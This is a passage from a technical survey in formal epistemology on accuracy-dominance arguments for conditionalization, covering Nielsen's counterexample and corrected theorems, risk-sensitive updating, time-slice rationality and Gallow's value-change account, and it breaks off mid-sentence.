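According to the last part of Pettigrew and Briggs's theorem, nothing even weakly dominates a strategy that is both probabilistic and conditionalizing. Nielsen's counterexample to this claim depends on evidence with prior credence 0, because a conditionalizing plan can respond to such evidence in any way.

### The counterexample

There are three possible worlds, and you will learn whether world 1 is actual. Your prior credences in worlds 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1/2 and 1/2. If you learn that world 1 is not actual, you plan to keep a credence of 1/2 in each of worlds 2 and 3. If you learn that it is actual, you plan to become certain of world 2.

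A more sensible plan is the same except that you become certain of world 1 when you learn "world 1". Both plans conditionalize on your prior. Nielsen compares them by the Brier score over all eight propositions. If world 1 is actual, someone certain of world 2 is completely wrong about the four propositions that are true in exactly one of worlds 1 and 2, so her score is 4, while someone certain of world 1 scores 0.

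| Inaccuracy | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Absurd plan | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensible plan | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior with absurd plan | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Prior with sensible plan | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The strategy in the last row weakly dominates the one above it, although both are probabilistic and conditionalizing.

### Why the argument fails, and not just the proof

A probabilistic, conditionalizing strategy has the lowest expected inaccuracy by its own prior, and Pettigrew and Briggs inferred from this that nothing weakly dominates it. But your prior gives world 1 no weight, so the absurd plan has the same expected inaccuracy, 2, as a plan that is better in world 1 and equally good elsewhere. Both plans minimize expected inaccuracy, even though the second weakly dominates the first.

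Pettigrew and Briggs's argument needs the false claim because their norm rules out a strategy only if some alternative strongly dominates it and nothing even weakly dominates that alternative. Their theorem supplies a conditionalizing alternative for every strategy that doesn't conditionalize, but only the false claim guaranteed that nothing weakly dominates this alternative. Without that guarantee, the alternatives might all be dominated themselves, like the absurd plan, and the norm would then rule out no strategy.

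The argument still counts against the rival plan for the boxes, because the strategy that dominates that plan gives every world positive credence. But the argument was meant to count against every strategy that doesn't conditionalize.

### The corrected theorems

Nielsen keeps all of Pettigrew and Briggs's assumptions about inaccuracy, including temporal separability, and continues to assume that the evidence forms a partition. His Theorem 3 has three parts:

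- If the prior violates the probability axioms, or a planned response to evidence with positive prior credence does, some probabilistic and conditionalizing strategy strongly dominates the strategy. If the only violations are in responses to evidence with prior credence 0, such a strategy at least weakly dominates it.
- If a strategy does not conditionalize, some probabilistic and conditionalizing strategy strongly dominates it.
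- If a strategy is probabilistic and conditionalizing, nothing strongly dominates it, and no strategy that fails to conditionalize even weakly dominates it.

The first part fills a gap in the original argument. The believer with credence 1/3 in each box but 0.9 in "box 1 or box 2" has incoherent credences, but she can still satisfy the equation for conditionalizing by planning to follow the ratio formula. Pettigrew and Briggs had claimed only that strategies like hers are weakly dominated. Their norm applies only to strongly dominated strategies, so it didn't apply to hers.

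The third part is a weaker version of the false claim. No strategy can strongly dominate one that is probabilistic and conditionalizing, because it would then have lower expected inaccuracy by every prior, including the conditionalizing strategy's own, which is impossible. Nor can a strategy that doesn't conditionalize weakly dominate a probabilistic, conditionalizing one. If it did, then by the second part some other strategy would strongly dominate the non-conditionalizing strategy, and would therefore strongly dominate the conditionalizing one too.

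Theorem 4 concerns Blackwell plans, which give no credence to worlds that the evidence excludes. Nielsen names them after David Blackwell, who studied a similar condition in probability theory. When a plan conditionalizes on a probabilistic prior, it can violate this condition only in its responses to evidence with prior credence 0. The theorem has two parts:

- If a conditionalizing strategy with a probabilistic prior is not Blackwell, some strategy that is probabilistic, conditionalizing and Blackwell weakly dominates it.
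- If a strategy is probabilistic, conditionalizing and Blackwell, nothing even weakly dominates it.

For the first part, suppose you are certain that the prize is in box 3, but plan to have credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in boxes 1, 2 and 3 if you learn that it isn't in box 3. Counting only the three propositions that name a single box, those credences score 0.74 whether the prize is in box 1 or box 2. Credences of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 would score 0.50 in either case. Your prior gave this evidence zero credence, so you can change your response to it and still conditionalize.

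To prove the second part, suppose that some alternative weakly dominates the strategy. It must have the same prior, because strict propriety implies that any other prior has higher expected inaccuracy by the lights of yours, and no plan could make up the difference. So it must plan a different response to some evidence E, and that response must be at least as accurate as yours in every world in E. The credences you plan to have on learning E give all their weight to worlds in E. Expected inaccuracy calculated from those credences is therefore no higher for the alternative response than for yours, which contradicts strict propriety. The proof works even if E has prior credence 0, because this expectation is calculated from the planned credences.

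The Blackwell condition still permits many different plans. If you are certain that the prize is in box 3, you may plan to respond to news that it isn't with credences of 1/2 and 1/2 in boxes 1 and 2, with 3/4 and 1/4, or with certainty in box 1. Nothing dominates any of these plans. Your prior gives boxes 1 and 2 probability zero, so there are no odds between them for the plan to preserve. Defending one particular response would therefore require conditional credences that don't come from the ratio formula, as Popper and Rényi proposed.

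### Choosing a norm

Nielsen considers three norms that differ in the kind of dominance they use. Under each, a strategy is irrational if some alternative dominates it and nothing dominates that alternative.

| Dominance over the strategy | Dominance the alternative must escape | Theorems needed | What the norm requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | 3 and 4 | A plan that conditionalizes, a probabilistic prior, and probabilistic responses to evidence with positive prior credence |
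| Strong | Strong | 3 | The same |
| Weak | Weak | 3 and 4 | A strategy that is probabilistic, conditionalizing and Blackwell |

The norm in the first row is Pettigrew and Briggs's. Theorem 3 gives a conditionalizing strategy that strongly dominates your original one. If this new strategy isn't Blackwell, Theorem 4 gives another that weakly dominates it and therefore strongly dominates the original. Nothing even weakly dominates the resulting strategy, so the norm applies. Nielsen thus recovers the original conclusion without changing the norm. Theorem 3 also covers incoherent strategies, which adds the requirement to be probabilistic.

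The second norm yields the same conclusions without Theorem 4. Nielsen points out that it no longer matches the norm used to defend probabilism, and that someone who accepts both norms would have to explain the difference. This seems a minor problem, because Predd and colleagues derive from their theorem that if anything weakly dominates a credence function, some coherent credence function strongly dominates it. The two norms therefore rule out the same credence functions, and we could use the second for credences as well as strategies.

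There is also a practical reason to prefer the second norm. Suppose you can either take nothing or name a positive whole number n. If you name n, you receive n dollars if a coin lands heads and one dollar if it lands tails. Taking nothing is plainly irrational, but the first norm doesn't rule it out, because every number you could name is weakly dominated by any larger one. The second norm rules out taking nothing and permits naming any number.

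Neither norm rules out the absurd plan, since nothing strongly dominates it. The third norm does rule it out, and it too can match the norm for credences, because only incoherent credence functions are weakly dominated. Its drawback is that it rules out a strategy because it does worse in a world that you are certain is not actual. Your prior gives the absurd plan and the sensible one the same expected accuracy, so someone who cares only about expected accuracy could choose either.

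Pettigrew and Briggs cannot easily object to this. They wanted an argument that doesn't rely on the prior, and they write that someone who aims at accuracy should avoid credence functions that are even weakly dominated. If that is right for credence functions, it is hard to see why it would not also be right for strategies.

### A gap in the new proof

Nielsen also wanted simpler proofs, which he expects to be easier to generalize. He drops Pettigrew and Briggs's transfinite sequence and keeps only the first improvement, the nearest weighted average of the points built from the old strategy. This new strategy strongly dominates the old one, and he concludes that it conditionalizes. The published article draws the same conclusion. A later notice, *Correction to: Accuracy-dominance and conditionalization* (Nielsen 2021), concerns only copyright and open access.

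The conclusion doesn't follow, because those points still contain parts of the old plan. In the box example, the new strategy has a planned credence of 0.67 in box 1 but a conditional credence of only 0.625. The 0.67 comes from

0.40 + 0.36 × 0.75,

where 0.75 is the credence in the old plan. With the new plan's own 0.67 in its place, the sum is only 0.64.

The short alternative to the transfinite sequence also closes this gap. The strategy to use is one with the least total inaccuracy over the worlds, among those that are at least as accurate as the nearest average in every world. Such a strategy exists because the set of these strategies is closed, by continuity, and bounded, since credences lie between 0 and 1. The inaccuracies of these strategies are finite even on a measure that allows infinite penalties, because the nearest average is strictly more accurate than the old strategy in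 every world.

Nothing weakly dominates the chosen strategy, so it must be probabilistic, conditionalizing and Blackwell. Applied to the rival plan, this procedure yields a prior of about 0.415, 0.222 and 0.363 over the three worlds and a planned credence of about 0.65. The resulting strategy scores 0.765, 1.761 and 0.627 in those worlds, lower in each than the original strategy's 0.792, 1.792 and 0.667, which is consistent with Nielsen's theorem.

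### Dominance without a plan

Later work extends the dominance argument beyond plans of this kind. Pettigrew (2020) applies it to evidence that may be false, and Rooyakkers applies it to actual changes of credence. Rooyakkers's argument doesn't require a plan or a list of what you might have learned, so it applies even to van Fraassen's believer, who doesn't decide how to update until she has the evidence.

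Rooyakkers scores a pair consisting of your prior and the credences you adopt after learning E. In worlds where E is true, the pair's inaccuracy is the sum of the two inaccuracies. In every other world, the later credences get the same score whatever they are. This follows Gallow's suggestion that learning E gives you reason to stop valuing accuracy in worlds that E excludes.

Suppose you learn that box 3 is empty and move from 1/3 in each box to 3/4 in box 1 and 1/4 in box 2. If we set the fixed score at 0, this pair of credence functions has the same scores as your original strategy. Another strategy dominates that one, so you would have been more accurate in every world with its prior and its response. In general, if your prior is probabilistic, the pair avoids strong dominance exactly when you have conditionalized. To avoid weak dominance, you must also have become certain of E, but this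 adds a requirement only if E had prior credence 0.

The argument depends heavily on the fixed score. If the prize is in box 3, your prior still loses points for inaccuracy, but your later credences don't. If we left that world out of the comparison, a prior of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 would be more accurate than 1/3 in each box in every remaining world. The argument would then imply that it is irrational not to be certain of the evidence before receiving it. Rooyakkers avoids this by judging each set of credences in light of the evidence you had at the time. That is reasonable, but it adds a premise about evidence.

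The same premises yield a norm for forgetting, which Michael Titelbaum had proposed on other grounds. If you lose exactly the information E, your new credences conditional on E should equal your old credences. Suppose you had credence 1/2 in each of the first two boxes and then forget that box 3 is empty. You may move to 1/3 in each box, or to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, but not to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Rooyakkers points out that anyone who accepts the argument about learning must also accept the argument about forgetting.

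For uncertain evidence, Rooyakkers adopts Dunn's proposal to multiply the accuracy of your later credences in each cell of the partition by the ratio of your new credence in that cell to your old one. Park's approach uses the same factors in the example of Paul, Jeff and Taj. This gives a dominance argument for Jeffrey's rule, but because the factors come partly from your prior, the argument loses some of the independence from the prior that made dominance attractive.

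### Plans for all-or-nothing beliefs

Rooyakkers (2025), in *Dutch Strategies, Accuracy-Dominance, Lockean Beliefs, and their Plannings*, gives a similar argument about people who simply believe some propositions and not others. Suppose a true belief is worth T and a false one is worth F, where F is negative. Believing something with probability x then has an expected value of

xT + (1 − x)F,

which is above 0 when x is greater than −F/(T − F). With T = 1 and F = −2, this threshold is 2/3.

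The calculation assigns a value of 0 to any proposition you don't believe. Under the paper's official definition, you gain value by disbelieving falsehoods and lose value by disbelieving truths, which would put the threshold at 1/2 regardless of T and F. But the paper's proof about the threshold uses 0, so 0 is the better reading.

On this reading, your beliefs and planned beliefs avoid strong dominance on every measure with a given threshold exactly when a single probability function fits both. The function must give each proposition you now believe a probability of at least the threshold, and each proposition you don't believe a probability of at most the threshold. For each piece of evidence to which it gives positive probability, its probabilities conditional on that evidence must fit the beliefs you plan to have on learning it in the same way.

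Suppose the threshold is 2/3 and you believe "box 1 or box 2", "box 1 or box 3" and "box 2 or box 3". Their probabilities add up to 2, so they can all reach 2/3 only if each box has probability 1/3. If you also plan to believe that the prize is in box 1 on learning that box 3 is empty, no single probability function meets the threshold for all four beliefs, because the conditional probability of box 1 is only 1/2. The measure in the table keeps the threshold at 2/3 but gives some beliefs more weight than others.

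| Value of each belief | Prize in box 1 | Prize in box 2 | Prize in box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Box 1 or box 2" | 3 | 3 | −6 |
| "Box 2 or box 3" | −10 | 5 | 5 |
| Planned belief in "box 1" | 5 | −10 | 0 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −1 |

You would do better in every world by giving up all three. But with equal weights, the totals would be 0, 0 and −1, and no other combination of beliefs and planned beliefs would do better in every world.

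This differs importantly from Nielsen's theorem, which applies to each legitimate measure separately. With all-or-nothing beliefs, you might reply that you weight every proposition equally and that nothing strongly dominates your beliefs by that standard. Rooyakkers proposes a norm that you violate if your beliefs are dominated on at least one permissible measure and some other set of attitudes is undominated on all of them. The defence is that a measure is a standard for evaluating beliefs, whether or not the believer adopts it. But it still isn't clear why one unfavourable weighting should outweigh all the others.

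Ruling out weak dominance as well requires the probability function that fits your beliefs to give every world positive probability. Your planned beliefs must therefore include the evidence itself. This requirement is the counterpart of the Blackwell condition.

### Infinitely many worlds

Nielsen's theorems assume finitely many worlds, and the third part of Theorem 3 can fail without that assumption. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) illustrates the problem with an example from Lester Dubins. In one version, someone picks a positive whole number by a method that depends on a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the number n has probability 1/2ⁿ. If it lands tails, every number is equally likely, so each has probability 0, even though one of them is certain to be picked. The axioms of probability allow this if they require only that the probabilities of finitely many exclusive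 propositions add up.

You will learn the number but not how the coin landed. Your credence in heads is 1/2 now. Whatever the number is, your credence in heads conditional on it is 1, because that number had probability 0 on tails. Conditionalization is therefore sure to make you certain of heads. The table gives the Brier scores for heads alone, adding the scores for your present and later credences.

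| Credence in heads | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 now, 1 after learning the number | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| 3/4 now, 3/4 after learning the number | 1/8 | 9/8 |

The second strategy is more accurate than the first by 1/8 in every world, even though the first conditionalizes. *Dominating countably many forecasts* proves a more general result for strictly proper measures that meet an additional condition, and shows by example that the result can fail without that condition.

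Requiring countable additivity, which extends the addition rule to infinite sequences of exclusive propositions, excludes the example. The probabilities of the individual numbers must then add up to 1 on tails as well, so they can't all be 0. However, in *Accuracy, Probabilism and Bayesian Update in Infinite Domains*, Pruss (2022) finds that in many natural cases with countable additivity, there are strictly proper accuracy measures that support arguments for Bayesian updating but not for probabilism. He also finds that in some natural cases with only finite additivity, no strictly proper measure exists.

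Pruss also considers measuring inaccuracy with nets, which generalize infinite sequences, instead of single numbers. Strictly proper measures of this kind exist in every infinite case and can support an argument for updating, but it is an open question whether they can support one for probabilism. Nielsen's norm requires both a probabilistic prior and a plan that conditionalizes on it, so an infinite version of his argument would need an answer to that question.

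## Accuracy over time: adding scores, risk and keeping to a plan

In Nielsen's corrected theorems, a strategy's score is still the inaccuracy of its prior plus the inaccuracy of the credences its plan yields. Adding them lets a gain in accuracy at one time offset a loss at another. If you didn't allow that, no strategy would count as better than yours in the three-box example, because nothing dominates either your prior or your plan taken alone.

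### Why add the scores?

Pettigrew and Briggs acknowledge that scoring a strategy is a larger step than scoring a plan, and they present temporal separability as an extension of additivity. Pettigrew's later doubts about additivity make this comparison less helpful. In the work where he drops the sum over propositions, he still adds the inaccuracy of the prior to that of the later credences, and he leaves for future work whether the argument needs this second sum.

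Pettigrew and Briggs's proof relies in two places on adding the prior's inaccuracy to the plan's. The distance between the point for a strategy and the point for a world equals the strategy's inaccuracy only because both are sums over the prior and the planned credences. The argument that nothing dominates a conditionalizing strategy also adds the prior's expected inaccuracy to the plan's.

Other ways of combining the scores can lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose a strategy's score at a world is the higher (less accurate) of its two Brier scores there.

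| Prior in boxes 1, 2 and 3 | Planned credence in box 1 if box 3 is empty | Prize in box 1 | Prize in box 2 | Prize in box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.389 | 1.125 | 0.722 |
| 0.51, 0.145, 0.345 | 0.70 | 0.380 | 1.110 | 0.710 |

The strategy in the top row conditionalizes. The one below it does not, since 0.51 divided by 0.655 is about 0.78. Yet the second strategy has the lower score in every world, so a defender of the dominance argument needs a reason to prefer the sum.

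Pettigrew and Briggs's reason is that it is better to be more accurate over a lifetime, "in total or on average". With two moments, the average is half the total, so both rank strategies the same way. But someone could value lifetime accuracy and measure it in some other way. Ye, in *It Can Be Rational to Change Priors*, suggests that we might also care whether accuracy improves over time, and how fast. An unweighted sum is the same whether the score goes from 0.7 to 0.1 or from 0.1 to 0.7.

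### What unequal weights allow

The weighted version of temporal separability answers part of this worry. If you care more about where you end up, you can give the later score more weight. Weights can also represent duration, for example if you will hold your prior for a day and your later credences for a year. The weights can depend on which evidence arrives, because the best response to one piece of evidence doesn't depend on how much you care about the others.

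The weights must not, however, favour one of the worlds that the evidence leaves open. Suppose you care three times as much about your later accuracy if the prize is in box 1 as you do if it is in box 2, though you care equally about your present accuracy in every world. Let x be your planned credence in box 1 if box 3 is empty. By your prior of 1/3 in each box, the part of the expected total that depends on x is

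(1/3) × [3 × 2(1 − x)² + 2x²],

which is lowest at x = 3/4. The rival strategy now has the lowest expected total of all, so nothing dominates it.

If the factor of three also applied to the earlier score, the case for conditionalization would be restored. The case for the rival plan depends on a change, between the two times, in how much you value accuracy in one world relative to another. Temporal separability rules out such changes by assumption. This seems reasonable if you value only accuracy, but a critic could fairly ask for an argument.

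### Giving up accuracy now for accuracy later

If total accuracy is worth pursuing, it may also be worth giving up some expected accuracy now to gain more later. In Ye's example, you have credence 1/2 in each of two worlds. God promises to tell you which world is actual if you first change your credences to 1/3 and 2/3 without any new evidence.

| | Expected Brier score now | Expected Brier score later | Total |
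|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Change to 1/3 and 2/3 | 5/9 | 0 | 5/9 |

Ye concludes that the change can be rational, and thinks less dramatic cases are common. People are better at finding flaws in reasoning that goes against their beliefs, so adopting a new view may help you see what was wrong with the old one. A scientist who becomes confident in a theory may also work harder to test it. Ye expects such changes to become rarer as an inquiry goes on and less is left to learn.

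Pettigrew and Briggs's theorem doesn't imply that you should make the change, because it assumes that your strategy doesn't affect the evidence you receive. But they added the scores on the grounds that lifetime accuracy is valuable, and that is also a reason to accept God's offer. You could refuse the offer by following Konek and Levinstein, who judge a state of belief by its fit with the world and not by its effects. The total would then measure how well a prior and a plan together fit the world, but you could no longer defend it by saying that a more accurate life is a better one to bring about.

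### Risk-weighted expected utility

Pettigrew and Briggs preferred dominance partly because some decision theorists reject expected utility. One such theorist is Lara Buchak, whose theory lets a rational person give extra weight to bad outcomes. For a gamble with two outcomes, its value is

worst utility + r(probability of the better outcome) × (better utility − worst utility).

The function r represents your attitude to risk. It rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², a fair coin toss that gives you 10 units of utility or nothing is worth 1/4 × 10 = 2.5, so you would rather have 5 for certain. With more outcomes, you start with the utility of the worst and add each successive improvement, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

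This attitude doesn't suit the Brier score. Suppose r(x) = x² and your credence in rain is 0.8. The risk-weighted penalty is 0.256 for your own credence and 0.230 for a credence of 0.64, so you would want to switch to 0.64. From there you would want to switch to 1/2, still without any evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2020), in *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive*, therefore replace strict propriety with a condition called r-propriety, on which your own credence must have a lower risk-weighted penalty than any other. When r(x) = x², one measure that satisfies it gives a credence of y in a proposition with truth value v the penalty

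(v − y)² / max(y, 1 − y).

If your credence is p, and p and y are both at least 1/2, the risk-weighted penalty for y is y − p²(2 − 1/y). This is lowest at y = p.

### Does the dominance argument rely on expected utility?

Campbell-Moore and Salow say that Pettigrew and Briggs's argument presupposes risk neutrality, even though its only decision rule is dominance. They reason that the argument needs a strictly proper measure, and that strict propriety is plausible only for people who maximize expected utility.

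We can test this by running a dominance argument with the new measure. Suppose you have credence 1/2 in rain and 1/2 in no rain. Each gets a penalty of 1/2, so the total is 1 whatever the weather. With the incoherent credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the penalties are 0.16/0.6 and 0.36/0.6, which add up to about 0.87, again whatever the weather. The incoherent credences strongly dominate the coherent ones, so a risk-sensitive believer can't simply use her own measure in the old theorem. She might refuse to add up penalties over propositions, but Campbell-Moore and Salow doubt that an attractive measure of this kind exists for a whole credence function.

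Their claim is right about the usual defence of strict propriety, which is that rational people should not expect other credences to be more accurate than their own. It goes too far if it means that the theorem itself assumes expected utility. Someone might think that the Brier score is the correct measure of distance from the truth for geometrical reasons like Leitgeb and Pettigrew's. The theorem would then apply to her whatever her attitude to risk, since Buchak's theory also rules out strongly dominated options. But she would sometimes prefer other credences to her own without new evidence. The dominance argument therefore avoids the dispute about risk only if someone can defend a proper measure without appealing to expectations.

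### Which plan should a risk-sensitive believer prefer?

Campbell-Moore and Salow also apply Buchak's theory directly to updating plans. In the three-box example, suppose r(x) = x² and you score only your credence in box 1, using the new measure. The world with the highest penalty then gets a weight of 5/9, the next 3/9 and the last 1/9.

| Planned credence in box 1 if box 3 is empty | Prize in box 1 | Prize in box 2 | Prize in box 3 | Risk-weighted penalty |
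|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 3/4 | 0.083 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 0.61 | 0.249 | 0.610 | 0 | 0.422 |

Conditionalizing does no better than the rival plan, and you would prefer a credence of about 0.61 to either. By symmetry, 0.39 is just as good.

This happens because you are sure of a perfect score if the prize is in box 3. If boxes 1 and 2 were the only possibilities, you would give the worse one three times the weight of the better one, and 1/2 would be best. With box 3 included, the ratio is only five to three, so you can be less cautious. *Taking risks and picking posteriors* (2020) traces a similar departure from conditionalization to the same feature. Whichever world was the best case for your prior, the best case for your later credences is the one where the evidence makes you certain of the truth. The paper also questions whether conflicting with conditionalization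 is a good enough reason to dismiss a risk-sensitive rule.

For evidence that settles a single yes-or-no question, Campbell-Moore and Salow narrow the best plan to at most fourteen candidates. Conditionalizing is almost never the best plan unless you are neutral about risk, and sometimes the best plan is to ignore the evidence. Suppose your credence in X is 0.7 given E and 0.8 given not-E, and your credence in E is 0.5. With the same r and measure, the risk-weighted penalty is 0.375 for keeping your credence in X at 0.75 and 0.385 for conditionalizing.

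They think you should compare possible responses to E across only the worlds where E is true, as Leitgeb and Pettigrew did, and they do not conclude that risk-sensitive people should update in these ways. If r(xy) = r(x)r(y), as when r(x) = x², leaving out the other worlds is enough to give conditionalization.

Other attitudes to risk need a correction. Suppose a friend might offer you a bet on a fair coin that wins 2 or loses 1, and your r gives extra weight to likely improvements and less weight to unlikely ones. If you merely leave out the worlds without an offer, you could plan to refuse the bet when the offer has probability 1/2 but accept it when the offer has probability 0.9, although the coin's odds are the same. Campbell-Moore and Salow avoid this by rescaling either the probabilities or r to the worlds in E. Conditionalization then follows for every r. But rescaling the probabilities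 means dividing them by c(E), as a conditionalizer does, and they are unsure whether rescaling r avoids the same circularity.

So you would prefer one credence when assessing a whole plan and another when assessing your response to the evidence you have. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue for following the second assessment, using an example from the economist Maurice Allais in which you hold one of 100 lottery tickets and must choose between two prize schemes.

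| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Risky | $0 | $5m | $1m |

Suppose $5m is worth twice as much to you as $1m, and r(x) = x². Safe is worth 1 and Risky about 0.99, so you plan to choose Safe if you learn that your ticket is among the first eleven. But once you learn this, Risky is worth about 1.65 and Safe is still worth 1. You foresaw that you might get this news, and you now have good reason to abandon your plan. Defenders of "resolute choice" would tell you to stick to the plan, but Campbell-Moore and Salow find this implausible.

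### From a plan to an actual change of belief

Abandoning the plan violates the principle that a rational person carries out her plan unless something happens that she had not allowed for. Sarah Paul calls this principle Diachronic Continence. It is one of the premises that could link an argument about plans to a conclusion about actual updating.

Rooyakkers asks why failing to follow a plan should be an epistemic fault. Plans take time and effort to make, so there may be practical reasons to stick to them, but the principle doesn't mention accuracy. You might have an accuracy-based reason to adopt a plan you don't want to follow. Suppose you think 1/2 is the right credence, but you know you are so contrary that planning to adopt 3/4 would lead you to adopt 1/2. Then you should plan to adopt 3/4.

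Rooyakkers also considers interpreting a plan as a disposition. If you don't conditionalize, you can't have been disposed to, so you were at fault before the evidence arrived. This removes the need for the extra principle. But it works only if your present state determines exactly how you will respond, and most people's dispositions are less precise than that.

Changing your mind is another way to depart from a plan. Pettigrew and Briggs see nothing irrational in buying cinema tickets in the morning and selling them at a loss in the afternoon, because each choice seemed best to you when you made it. Likewise, if you have credence 1/3 in each box and later decide that 3/4 is the right response to the news, their argument does not require you to move to 1/2.

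Pettigrew and Briggs still think the argument supports a wide-scope norm for actual updating, which forbids the combination of those earlier and later credences. This is hard to reconcile with the cinema example, because buying and then selling the tickets is also a dominated combination, and they think it can be rational. The wide-scope norm also leaves little room for a change of mind once your earlier credences are in the past. Under the assumptions of Meacham's proof, it then requires you to conditionalize. They would do better to defend only the norm on plans, or to explain why a change of mind excuses the cinema-goer but not the believer.

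### Does rationality apply only at a time?

On a "time-slice" view, rationality constrains only the attitudes you have at a single time. If you were consistent yesterday and are consistent today, you have met all its requirements. Campbell-Moore and Salow report that Christensen, Sarah Moss and Brian Hedden have argued that it is hard to see why you should defer to your own earlier judgements more than to those of an equally rational and well-informed stranger.

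Pettigrew and Briggs reply that they argue for consistency over time rather than simply assuming it. They say that it is better to have accurate beliefs than inaccurate ones, both at any moment and over a lifetime, so a combination that makes your life less accurate in every world than an alternative would is flawed. They acknowledge that a sceptic could answer that only accuracy at a time matters, or that being dominated over time is a misfortune that is nobody's fault. They are not sure how to settle the dispute.

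The sceptic seems to have the better case here. Suppose you have credence 1/3 in each box and your sister, who has learned that box 3 is empty, has credences of 3/4 and 1/4 in the other two. If we add your accuracy scores together, the dominance theorem shows that other credences would have given a higher total in every world. Your family's accuracy is worth having too, but this mismatch doesn't make either of you irrational. To explain why the same mismatch is a fault when it is between one person's credences at different times, Pettigrew and Briggs would need to say why that person's accuracy over time is a single goal.

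Time-slice theorists can accept the norm on plans, because you have your prior and your plan at the same time. They may also be able to explain why actual beliefs should usually change as conditionalization requires. Ye reports that Hedden argues for this from the uniqueness thesis, which says that any body of evidence supports only one credence function. If the evidence you have at each time fixes your credences, your underlying standards will stay the same without any norm that links one time to another. But many Bayesians reject uniqueness, and the accuracy arguments for conditionalization don't establish it.

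### Learning as a change in what you value

In *Learning & Value Change*, Gallow wants an account of actual updating that doesn't depend on plans. His example is Daniel, a partisan who excuses Democrats caught in scandals and condemns Republicans caught in them, although he doesn't think a politician's party is evidence of whether an action was wrong. Daniel is irrational even if his beliefs all turn out to be true, and Gallow hopes to explain why by appealing to the pursuit of accuracy.

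Since a strictly proper measure always favours your present credences, something in this picture has to change from outside if you are to learn at all. Leitgeb and Pettigrew removed worlds from consideration or imposed constraints on the new credences. Gallow changes the values instead. When you learn E, you stop caring how accurate you are in worlds where E is false. If I is your original inaccuracy measure, the new one is

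I_E(c, w) = I(c, w) if E is true at w, and a constant k_w if E is false at w.

The constant may differ from world to world, but it must be the same for every credence function. You then minimize expected inaccuracy over all the worlds, using your old credences. The table shows this calculation for the three boxes, with Brier scores and a constant of 0.

| Possible credences in boxes 1, 2 and 3 | Expected inaccuracy on the old values | Expected inaccuracy on the new values |
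|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| 3/4, 1/4, 0 | 23/24 | 5/12 |

Before you learn that box 3 is empty, you expect your present credences to be the most accurate, and afterwards you expect to do best by conditionalizing. Any other constant would add the same amount to every entry in the last column, so it wouldn't affect the result.

On the usual view, you stop caring about accuracy in the box 3 world because you have become certain that it isn't actual. Gallow reverses this explanation and argues that you should become certain because you have stopped caring. He compares this with other experiences that can justify a change in values. Tasting Vegemite might give you a reason to value foods that contain it, and seeing a Jackson Pollock might give you a reason to value abstract art.

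This improves on Leitgeb and Pettigrew's derivation in one respect, because the quantity you minimize is a genuine expectation, with weights that sum to 1. The account also covers people who never had a plan, and it doesn't need Diachronic Continence. It doesn't lead to endless revision either, because your new credences are the best ones by your new values, so you will keep them until you learn something else.

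But the demand to respect evidence remains, and now applies to your values instead of your credences. Gallow accepts this, and says having learned E is reason enough to stop valuing accuracy in worlds where E is false. He admits he has no account of why an experience justifies one change in values and not another, but replies that every Bayesian needs a similar account of what evidence an experience provides.

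That reply covers only the worlds that E rules out. The derivation assumes that the news changes your values in no other way. If it also made you care three times as much about accuracy in the box 1 world as in the box 2 world, you would minimize expected inaccuracy by adopting a credence of 3/4 in box 1, as the rival plan recommends. A defender of that plan thinks that the news does favour box 1, and she could put this as a claim about values. To answer her, Gallow would have to show that her change in values is irrational, which doesn't follow from the goal of accuracy alone.

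The account also weakens the case for strict propriety. Once you have learned something, your new measure isn't proper, because someone with your old credences would expect your new credences to be more accurate than their own by that measure. Gallow argues that this is harmless, because the usual arguments for propriety assume that your values never change. If they can change, you can always regard your own credences as the best without having a proper measure. But his derivation requires the measure you started with to be proper, and without that assumption the usual arguments no longer show that it was. He suggests relying instead on Pettigrew's argument for the quadratic measure.

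Campbell-Moore and Salow point out that the choice of constant matters for risk-sensitive believers. In the earlier example, r(x) = x² and you score only your credence in box 1. If the constant penalty for the box 3 world is 0, you should respond to the news by adopting a credence of about 0.61 or 0.39. If it is 1, the box 3 world counts as the worst case and you should adopt 1/2. Both constants represent complete indifference to your accuracy in that world, so Gallow's proposal doesn't tell a risk-sensitive believer which credence to adopt.

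## Evidence that is false, or that does not form a partition

Every argument so far has assumed that exactly one of the propositions you might learn is true, and that you learn that one. Suppose you are about to look at a wall, and your prior credence is 1/2 in each of two cases. In the good case, the wall is red and the light is normal, and you learn that you are in the good case. In the bad case, the wall is white under red light, and you learn only the trivial proposition, which is true in both cases. Both propositions you might learn are true in the good case, so they do not form a partition.

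If you conditionalize on what you learn, you become certain that you are in the good case when you are, and your credence that you are in it stays at 1/2 when you are not. The table gives the Brier penalty for the single proposition "this is the good case".

| Plan | Good case | Bad case | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize on what you learn | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Move to 1 in the good case and 0 in the bad case | 0 | 0 | 0 |

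The second plan weakly dominates the first. The dominance argument for whole strategies also counts against conditionalization. With your prior of 1/2, the conditionalizing strategy has a total penalty of 0.25 in the good case and 0.50 in the bad case. A prior of 0.6 with the second plan has lower total penalties, 0.16 and 0.36, and nothing dominates that combination.

### Conditionalizing on having learned something

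Schoenfield proves a general result about such cases. Write L(E) for the proposition that E is the strongest thing you learn. You will learn exactly one strongest proposition, even if it is only the trivial one, so the propositions L(E) form a partition whether or not the propositions E do. Greaves and Wallace's theorem therefore applies to them. With a strictly proper measure, the plan with the highest expected accuracy is

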